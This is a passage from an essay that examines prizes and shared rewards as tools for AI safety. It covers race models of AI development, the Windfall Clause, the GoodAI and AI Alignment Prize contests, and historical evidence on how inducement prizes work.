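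The bill lists 16 areas in which the NSF could offer prizes. Safety, robustness and interpretability fall within the last area, which covers problems common to many AI systems. The only specific contest the NSF would have to run is on cancer, so it could carry out the programme without offering a safety prize. Each challenge would also have to be well defined and measurable, which would exclude much of alignment.

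The minimum prize would be another obstacle. The one-page summary from Cory Booker's office, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), describes it as at least $1 million per competition, but the bill itself requires at least $1 million per winner. Under the bill's wording, the NSF could not offer small prizes for partial ideas the way the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest did. Paying 32 winners would cost at least $32 million.

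The restriction on who can win also fits AI safety badly. A method that made AI systems safer would benefit Americans wherever its inventor lived, but a researcher in London or Toronto who was not a US citizen or permanent resident could not receive the money. Congress may still prefer the restriction because American taxpayers would pay for some of the prizes and the programme is meant to benefit the United States.

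Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. In June, PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the Senate version as with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which received it on 9 February. In May, Congress.wiki (2026) showed no action on the House version since its introduction, also on 9 February. The bill provides no money, so even if it passed, the NSF would need funds from Congress or outside donors before it could pay a winner.

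## Prizes and shared rewards in a race to build advanced AI

AI companies are already competing to build a system that outperforms people at most work. The first to succeed could earn far more in profits than any prize sponsor could offer, so a company that fears coming second has a reason to skimp on safety. A sponsor could offer a bonus for building such a system safely, or the companies could agree to share the gains. In a simple model of the race, the bonus and the sharing agreement have opposite effects.

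### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

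Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe;
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe;
- 0 if there is a disaster.

Enmity (*e*) is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. The second team's average payoff would then be almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore races only if

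*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can afford a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, but if it took more care than that, the other team would overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 when enmity is 1, which means an 80% chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.4, its safety rises to 0.5. The second team never wins, but the leader still takes risks to keep it from winning.

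The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, or not even that. The table applies its formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Only their own | 67% | 52% | 83% | 68% |
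| Everyone's | 67% | 35% | 83% | 60% |

*Chance of disaster*

Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. A contest with a public leaderboard could therefore make a race more dangerous. In this table, more teams also mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

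### A bonus for the winner or a payment to the loser

Armstrong and colleagues did not include prizes, but they are easy to add to the two-team model. The following calculations extend the paper and are not results from it.

Suppose a sponsor pays a bonus *p* to a team that wins safely. Overtaking the leader is now worth (1 + *p*)(*s* − *d*) to the second team, while letting the leader win is still worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can then afford a safety level of only

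*s* = (1 + *p*)*d*/(*p* + *e*).

When *d* = 0.2 and enmity *e* = 0.4, a bonus of 1 doubles the value of winning and lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.29. The bonus makes a disaster more likely, even though the sponsor pays only if the AI is safe, because the second team will accept more risk for a bigger reward. If *e* = 1, the bonus makes no difference, because losing is already worth nothing.

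Now suppose the sponsor pays an amount *q* to the loser after a safe win. Letting the leader win becomes worth (1 − *e* + *q*)*s*, so the leader's safety rises to

*s* = *d*/(*e* − *q*).

In the same example, a payment of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. The payment can be even smaller if it comes from the winner, because it then makes winning less attractive as well as losing more attractive. The formula then becomes *s* = (1 − *q*)*d*/(*e* − 2*q*).

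| Payment | Who pays | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 to a safe winner | Sponsor | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.2 to the loser after a safe win | Sponsor | 1.00 | 0% |
| About 0.11 to the loser after a safe win | Winner | 1.00 | 0% |

Sharing costs more when the teams are bitter rivals. If enmity is 1 and the lead is still 0.2, the sponsor must pay the loser 0.8, or the winner must give the loser about 0.44. If the teams are level, complete safety requires that each team gain as much from a rival's safe win as from its own.

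### What the model leaves out

The loser's payment depends on the winner's AI being safe, which may not be clear for years. If the sponsor paid too soon, it might reward the loser for letting an unsafe system win.

Paying losers could also attract teams that enter only to collect the money. The companies could limit payments to developers that were near the front on a fixed date, but this would favor established companies over newcomers.

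The model also assumes that all teams agree on the risk and can see how careful their rivals are. A team that wrongly believed its system was safe would see no reason to slow down for safety, whatever it was offered for losing. A team that could not check its rival's precautions might assume they were poor and cut its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model could include uncertainty about safety, different levels of enmity between teams, and choices made over time.

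*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simplified race considered their opponent's previous choice and who was ahead. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the model's focus on the team in second place, although people playing a game may behave differently from companies.

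### When every team has to pay to compete

In the model above, competing costs nothing. Two economists instead treated the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner earns anything. If a team spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the team's chance of winning is

*a* × *x*/(*b* + *x* + *y*).

Here *a* is the highest chance the team could reach, and *b* reflects how hard the research is. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without losing money on average.

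If winning is worth 1 and each unit of research costs *k*, a team breaks even when the two teams together buy *a*/*k* − *b* units. The team with the higher limit buys up to that limit, and the other stays out because it would lose money. For example, if *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.1 for both teams, but *a* is 0.4 for one and 0.3 for the other, their limits are 3 and 2 units. The stronger team buys 3 units and has a 30% chance of success, while the weaker team buys none.

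The economists concluded that few teams would compete seriously. In their model, several teams take part only if their limits are equal or if the strongest team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning.

They also considered a second prize for a useful system that falls short of AGI. Suppose this prize in the example is worth half as much as AGI and the stronger team's highest chance of earning it is 60%. The team would then buy 6 units of research instead of 3, and its chance of building AGI would rise from 30% to 34%. A second prize differs from a payment to the loser of a race because a team has to do more research to earn it.

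The economists accepted that a second prize would make public control more urgent, but they still recommended that governments offer one because it would raise the cost of competing and limit the number of teams. This argument is weak because the model usually has only one active team even without a second prize. The model shows that the prize would increase research, but it contains no measure of safety, so it can't show whether that research would be safer.

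The proposed tax addresses safety more directly. Governments would tax the winner's gains at a low rate if its AI was safe and at up to 100% if it was dangerous. In the example, a 50% tax would cut the stronger team's research from 3 units to 1 and its chance of building AGI to 20%. A 75% tax would stop the research altogether. But governments would have to measure how dangerous an AI was before it caused serious harm, and companies might move to countries without the tax.

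The economists would combine the tax with public procurement, in which a coalition of governments would commission safe AI. The contract could limit the system's goals or its contact with the outside world. They compared this to nationalising AGI. Procurement could replace a race between companies inside the coalition, but not a race with countries outside it. Officials would also have to define "safe", which is as hard as writing a win condition for an alignment prize.

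### How much of the reward goes to the winner

The speed of a race can also make it dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe, and a catastrophe at one company would ruin all three.

In the main version, half of the industry's eventual value goes to whichever company wins commercial leadership, and the three companies divide the rest equally. Arriving early improves a company's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

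| Share of value reserved for the winner | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

For every $100 of value, cutting the winner's share from 50% to 25% guarantees each company $25 instead of about $17. The companies then compete for $25 instead of $50, so they have less reason to hurry.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the advantage of arriving early so that the companies would spend half their computing power on capability. At that risk, competition for the winner's share explained 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule on speed. When he assumed a 25% risk instead, it explained 44%. Both percentages are averages over two ways of doing the calculation.

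The model also suggests that a race would reduce the benefit of an ordinary safety prize. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by speeding up, so the chance would fall only to 66%. The research would still be worth having, but a sponsor that ignored the speedup would overestimate its value.

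Gan finds that if the companies all published every advance immediately, they would slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, because nobody could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, because they studied teams that learn how capable their rivals are, whereas Gan's companies share the capability itself. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

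### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also promise to share extreme profits with the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that they commit to this before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The expected cost would then be low, because any one company would be very unlikely to have to pay.

The amount due would depend on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Like an income tax, each rate would apply only to profits within its band:

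| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when gross world product is $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. It pays $488 billion in total, just under 10% of its profit.

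O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs and to reduce inequality, not to slow a race. But a donation would also make winning less valuable. If both teams in the earlier race model promised to give away 10% of the value of winning, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 at an enmity of 0.4 but would not change at an enmity of 1. Only the second team's promise matters, because the leader takes risks only to stop that team from overtaking. If the leader alone signed, its safety would stay at 0.5.

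The main objection is that a company might not pay. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* publishes a 2020 critique in which Leike, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a year. Even if drafting the clause had cost $10 million, the company could spend a million times that amount fighting it. By comparison, he put the ratio at under a thousand to one in a famous libel case McDonald's brought against two people with very little money.

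The $10 trillion figure is too high for the scale that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. In their example world, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $1.7 trillion. A reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since a company can hire only so many excellent lawyers, but the company would still have an enormous incentive to find a loophole. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an essay on how the clause would work under English law, raises the concern that there may be no adequate legal remedy if a developer breaks its promise.

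Nobody has settled who would distribute the money. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the distributors should be effective, accountable and legitimate, and that developers should be comfortable with them. These aims can conflict. A board that AI companies trust may not seem legitimate to people who have lost their jobs to AI, but the companies may refuse to sign if they don't trust the board.

Some critics would prefer elected governments to tax the profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but argue that a voluntary clause is easier to introduce and could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. The clause could also reduce what a company owes if its combined tax and donations became too high.

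### Agreements in 2026

The main agreement between developers in 2026 is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no provision for sharing rewards. Gan points out that it also sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much from racing as before.

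In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI was exploring ways to share its profits, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. These plans resemble the Windfall Clause more than a payment to the loser, because the money would go to the public rather than to rival developers.

### GoodAI's contest for ideas

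A sponsor can also pay for ideas about how to prevent a race. GoodAI, a Prague company founded by Marek Rosa, did this in 2018 while trying to build human-level AI itself.

The contest was the second round of the company's General AI Challenge, which began in February 2017. Entrants in the first round had to build AI that could use old skills to learn new ones. No one won, and Rosa (2017) announced in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that the top four efforts would share $7,000. He planned to launch the second round, called "Race Avoidance", that November.

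The contest "Solving the AI Race" opened in January 2018 and ran for four months. A GoodAI document, also titled *Solving the AI Race*, describes two problems for entrants to address. Developers might ignore safety to use AI sooner, and a few people might keep the benefits for themselves. Entrants could propose policies, model the race, or suggest a better way to study it. Each had to write a summary of no more than two pages, but could attach a longer paper of any length.

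The contest drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 entries. Staff read them all and gave the judges a shortlist without names. As well as Rosa, GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names the judges as the academics Danit Gal, Roman Yampolskiy and Virginia Dignum, and the investor Rodolfo Rosini. They gave each entry 0 to 3 points on five criteria:

- impact, or how much it could improve the chances of a good future;
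- feasibility, or how practical it was;
- acceptance, or how likely the people involved were to agree to it;
- integrity, or how ethical it was;
- novelty, or whether anyone had suggested it before.

The judges scored the entries independently and then met to compare results. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced three prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000:

| Prize | Winner | Entry |
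|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race* |
| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* |
| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | *A Theory of International AI Coordination* |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | *Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI* |
| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* |
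| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | *The AI Engineers' Guild* |

If the judges added the points, the scoring could have favoured harmless ideas over useful ones. An entry that scored 0 for impact but full marks on everything else would get 12 out of 15, while one that scored 2 on every criterion would get 10. The sponsor could have avoided this by setting a minimum score for impact. The judges also had to guess whether AI companies would accept a proposal, which a panel of people from those companies could have told them.

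The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa said the first stage was meant to collect as wide a range of ideas as possible. The next round would probably use more concrete measures of success and test whether solutions were robust.

Five of the winners discussed their ideas on a panel at a conference in Prague that August. Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of a journal. But GoodAI's *Round results* lists only the first two rounds, and neither it nor the contest page mentions a developer adopting any of the proposals.

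## What prizes have achieved, in general and for AI safety

In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind harvested corn into sheaves. The judges tried the entries in a field, decided none worked well enough, and withheld the medal. At the next year's show they gave it to an improved machine from the American inventor Cyrus McCormick, as Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas recount in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011).

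The medal seems to have worked, but it did not cause the basic invention. The society's representative had already seen McCormick machines that bound corn automatically at an 1876 exhibition in Philadelphia. The medal may have brought the improved version to England sooner, or McCormick might have improved the machine anyway.

A prize's effect depends on whether the work would have happened without it and what the entrants would otherwise have done with their time. Suppose a safety contest receives 100 useful entries, each from a different person. If 60 of the entrants would have written theirs anyway, the contest produced only 40. If 25 of the other 40 entrants put aside equally useful safety work to take part, the net gain is 15.

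Challenge Works reports that few studies have convincingly tested what prizes achieve. Prizes differ so much that they are hard to compare with each other, and a sponsor rarely has a similar problem without a prize to use as a comparison.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society's records come closer than most to such a comparison. Between 1839 and 1939 the society held 98 annual shows, and it usually announced the prizes a year ahead. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the judges made 1,986 awards. The number of prizes in a category, such as ploughs or dairy equipment, varied from year to year, so Brunt and colleagues could check whether entries and patents in a category rose when the society offered more prizes in it, after allowing for long-term trends.

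Patents are an imperfect measure because inventors patented only about a fifth of the machines they entered. As a rough test of quality, the researchers also counted the patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force beyond the third year.

| What the society announced | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash in total | +7% | No clear effect | Less than +1% | No clear effect |
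| One more medal of any kind | +12% | No clear effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | No clear effect | +16% | +23% |

The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number raised entry by about 23%, but larger prizes did not attract more people. (Challenge Works gives 33%, probably because the figure in the statistical model is 0.332, which is not itself a percentage.)

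These results suggest that inventors mainly wanted the society's approval. The cash typically covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, but a manufacturer could use an award to advertise every machine it sold afterwards. The society spent heavily on trials to make its approval worth having. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, while cash prizes averaged roughly £150 a show over the century.

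The evidence for medals is weaker than it looks in the table. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied, and it tended to offer cash in the same categories. Once the researchers allowed for the cash, most of the medal effects in the table became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect of a gold medal on patents could still be distinguished from zero, at 12%.

It is also odd that prizes raised patents only between 1856 and 1872, when the society rotated its prizes between three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Brunt and colleagues consider this the most reliable period, because the society could not steer prizes towards whatever was already advancing fast. But inventors also knew the schedule and could delay their patents until a prize year. If inventors in one group normally patented ten machines a year but held back one patent in each of the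 two years without prizes, the yearly totals would be nine, nine and twelve. The prize year would look a third better than the others, although the three-year total would still be 30.

Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that such delays could have inflated their results. They add that the study could have missed some of the benefit, since it did not count unpatented inventions or patents filed in other years.

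Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas tested whether inventors switched from other kinds of machine to those with prizes, and found no clear sign of it. Even people who never entered the contests filed more patents in categories with a gold medal. These people may have learned from the prize list which problems farmers wanted solved, or those categories may have been about to advance anyway. The 2011 working paper concluded that switching could not explain the rise in patents. The journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), says that it explains part of the rise, so some of the apparent gain came at the expense of other inventions.

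### Research topics after a recognition prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 scientific prizes, such as the Wolf Prize, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics. They matched each of these with five topics in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize, based on six measures that included papers, citations and new researchers.

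Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had:

- 40% more papers a year than the matched topics;
- 33% more citations;
- 37% more new researchers;
- 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists.

About 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matched topics, so a few extreme cases do not explain the averages.

Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused this growth. A committee may reward a scientist for a recent discovery that was going to attract other researchers anyway, and this would not show up in ten years of earlier growth figures. Grants do not seem to explain the difference. In a separate analysis, 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health also outgrew their matches, although their funding stayed level after the prize.

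Topics grew most after prizes for recent work. They also grew more after prizes specific to one discipline than after general science prizes. Money made little difference, as growth in citations was only about 2% higher when the prize included cash.

Some of the growth must have come from other topics, because more than half of the researchers new to a topic were already scientists. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that comparable scientists who did not win a prize then received fewer citations than expected. Science as a whole may therefore gain much less than 40%.

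A sponsor of AI safety prizes may want researchers to change topics in this way. If a prize draws a statistician from advertising research into alignment, safety research gains even if science as a whole produces no more papers. But safety research loses if the prize draws people away from a more important safety problem, which is one of Delaney's worries.

### Spending and collaboration in large technology contests

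In a 2021 doctoral dissertation, Sigurdson compared scientists who took part in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, with similar scientists who did not, more than 1,600 people in all. Over the next ten years, participants' number of different co-authors per year rose by 31% relative to nonparticipants. Participants were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines.

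Matching cannot fully control for people's reasons for entering a contest. A scientist who joins a team to build a driverless car may already like working with engineers from other fields. Companies also invested heavily in driverless cars in the years that followed, which would have created new partnerships even without the prize. More co-authors also do not necessarily lead to better research.

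Kay (2011) studied two American prizes for spacecraft. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for suborbital flight attracted 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million. The $2 million Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, for rocket-powered vehicles that could take off and land vertically, drew about $20 million of investment. According to Challenge Works' summary, Kay found that the X Prize sped up work already under way, while the lunar prize started work in an area where nobody had been active. Many teams cared more about publicity and credibility than about the cash.

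A sponsor that gets $100 million of work for $10 million has a bargain, but the full $100 million is still a cost to society. If one team could have reached the target for $25 million, the other $75 million was worth spending only if it produced something else, such as different designs, trained engineers or a better chance that somebody would succeed. The X Prize brought in new approaches, since 18 of the 26 teams came from outside the usual aerospace industry. But some of the work had already begun, so not all of the spending can be attributed to the prize.

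Heavy spending by losing entrants is therefore useful when they try different methods and others can learn from what they did, but it is mostly wasted when they repeat one another's work in secret.

The same is true of researchers' time. If each of the 197 proposals in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest took 30 hours, the entrants spent about 5,900 hours, or three working years, and the sponsor paid roughly $46 an hour. Most of the proposals repeated ideas that were already known. If the entrants were students, they at least learned something about alignment, but if they were experienced alignment researchers, the field may have lost most of three years of their work.

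### Inventors who stayed away

The economic historian Zorina Khan is more sceptical of prizes. Her study *Prestige and Profit* covers several thousand inducement prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. Khan matched the prizes with patent records and biographies, and found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually chose the patent.

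This does not contradict the evidence on farm machinery, because the Royal Agricultural Society let inventors have both. But it is a reason not to judge prizes only by the people who entered. In *Inventing Ideas* (2020), Khan accepts that prizes may help where there is no market for the result, or where the sponsor wants to draw attention to a neglected problem.

An alignment researcher rarely has a valuable patent as an alternative to prize money, but may well have a job offer. Someone with a promising method could earn far more at an AI company than from a $50,000 prize, and the company might keep the method private. A safety prize may therefore attract mainly people the companies have not hired, which helps a sponsor that wants to find new researchers but hurts one that wants the best ideas.

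### The AI Alignment Prize

AI safety prizes have mostly produced proposals, tests and essays. SafeBench gave prizes to several benchmarks, entrants in the Jane Street contest fully identified one of the three main triggers, and the essays in the AI Worldviews Contest barely changed the judges' minds. The benchmarks are probably the most useful of these results, but academics often publish benchmarks without a prize, so some of them might have been published anyway.

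The AI Alignment Prize gives a better idea of how entrants respond over time, because it ran for four rounds. The first was open from 3 November to 31 December 2017. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported more than 40 entries, "much more than we dared to hope for". They had planned to pay $5,000 but divided $15,000 between six winners. They then started a second round under the same rules, open until the end of March.

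By the fourth round there were about 30 fewer entries than in the first. In an online discussion, participants offered several explanations:

- **Discouragement.** Newcomers saw polished winning entries, some of them by professional researchers, and decided that they could not compete.
- **Novelty.** The first round attracted unusual interest, and later rounds drew as many entries as a prize of this size could normally expect.
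- **Rewarding existing work.** The money seemed to go to the best recent research, most of which would have happened anyway, so outsiders lost interest.
- **Too little time.** People will spend six months developing an idea only if they are confident that somebody will still offer a prize at the end.

The prize money alone does not explain the fall in entries. Split equally, $15,000 is $375 each for 40 entrants but $1,500 each for ten. If people had thought everyone had the same chance, the shrinking field should have drawn some of them back. The fall fits the idea that they expected the same strong researchers to win however many people entered. It also fits the novelty explanation, particularly if the first round used up ideas people already had. One past winner suggested surveying the entrants, which would have been a good way to find out why entries fell.

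The winners' accounts are mixed. One winner, who wrote an essay on the "learning-theoretic" agenda, which tries to give alignment a mathematical foundation, said that without the prize the essay would probably have appeared much later or not at all.

Another winner was a student who proposed "whitelisting", a way of limiting an AI system's side effects to an approved list. The student worked on the idea for five to ten hours a week while also studying and researching molecule design. The work began as part of an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a statistics project. The prize rewarded this work but probably didn't cause it. A second piece, which fixed a flaw in the first, took about 13 hours.

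One reader observed that the 16 cash awards seemed to have gone to people who already worked on alignment or had enough financial support to focus on it. The reader, who had a different job, had not entered because a competitive entry would have taken about a month. Even a one-in-ten chance of $5,000 is worth only $500 on average, which is very little for a month's work.

Another participant proposed splitting the prize in two. One half would be a conventional award for the best research. The other would pay for any work above a set standard, minus whatever salary or grant the author had already received for it. Someone with a $3,000 grant whose work earned a $5,000 award would get $2,000, and an unfunded student would get the full $5,000. This would direct more of the money to people who needed it, although the sponsor would have to check how much funding each person had already received.

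### Finding talent

Austin, the reader of Delaney's essay who valued prizes as a way to find talented people, thinks the amount of prize money matters little. He considers the book-review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten very good at finding writers, and found contests from Open Philanthropy that paid much more to be less successful. He thinks sponsors underestimate how much work it takes to approach possible entrants, make entering easy and give quick feedback.

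His view fits the evidence that cash is rarely the main attraction, but it is one person's impression of a few contests. Talented people tend to win contests, so a list of winners who later succeeded does not show that the contest discovered them. The whitelisting student was already applying to an alignment group and might have entered the field without the prize.

One participant in the AI Alignment Prize discussion concluded that a prize for the best work was not the best use of the money. The participant argued that beginners needed gradual rewards, so a flat subsidy for their study and mentoring might be better.

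At a salary of $60,000 a year, $15,000 pays a junior researcher for three months, or about 500 hours. If the 40 entries in the first round took 20 hours each, the same money spent on prizes bought 800 hours. But the researcher could spend all three months on one problem, abandoning what failed and building on what worked, while most entrants would stop after 20 hours.

Salaries and grants are therefore likely to buy more finished research once a funder knows whom to pay, and a contest is more useful before then. A funder could split the same $15,000, spending $5,000 on a small contest and $10,000 to employ the most promising newcomer for two months. The funder also wouldn't have to judge someone's ability from a single winning entry.

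### An annual award for AI safety

Austin also suggested a "Nobel prize for ai safety" in August 2026. Each year a trusted panel would choose the best work in technical safety, policy and field-building. He thinks the main reward would be prestige, with money optional, and that the award would help outsiders see what good safety work looks like. Another reader, Chris Leong, replied that money could help establish the prestige.

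The studies of farm machinery and scientific topics give this idea some support. Medals seem to have worked at least as well as cash, and research topics grew most after prizes for recent work. But the Royal Agricultural Society, which awarded the medals, had a royal charter, expensive public trials and shows that typically drew about 100,000 visitors. A new safety award would have to earn its reputation, and Leong may be right that a large cash prize is the quickest way to attract attention.

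An annual award would probably be worse than an open contest at finding newcomers. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* discusses the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's observation that there are more scientific prizes than there used to be, but still few winners, because the same people often win several. Judges of an AI safety award would likewise tend to choose researchers they already knew. A separate category for people in their first two years in the field would help.

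The award could also pay for future work. Some scientific prizes, such as the Louis-Jeantet Prize for Medicine, include more than half a million euros to support the winner's research. The safety award would then be partly a grant, awarded on the basis of past work. This would suit independent researchers best, since those at AI companies already have salaries and computing power.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

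No published study appears to compare prizes with other ways of paying for AI safety research. The most useful missing comparisons are:

- how much good research $1 million buys as prizes, and how much it buys as grants or salaries;
- whether people who narrowly win a safety contest do more safety work afterwards than people who narrowly lose;
- whether newcomers who arrive through contests stay in the field longer than those who arrive through courses or fellowships;
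- how much other safety work entrants put aside in order to compete.

Sponsors already have the judges' scores, so they could cheaply compare entrants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. They would need to check a few years later who was still working on safety and what they had published. To measure the work that entrants put aside, sponsors could ask them, before the results, what they would have done without the contest. The answers would be imperfect, but entrants would find it harder to answer honestly after winning.

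Ideally, a funder would compare prizes with grants by randomly assigning people to one or the other. If 20% of people produced something valuable under one arrangement and 10% under the other, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few safety contests have attracted even 200 entries, so several sponsors would probably have to run the trial together.
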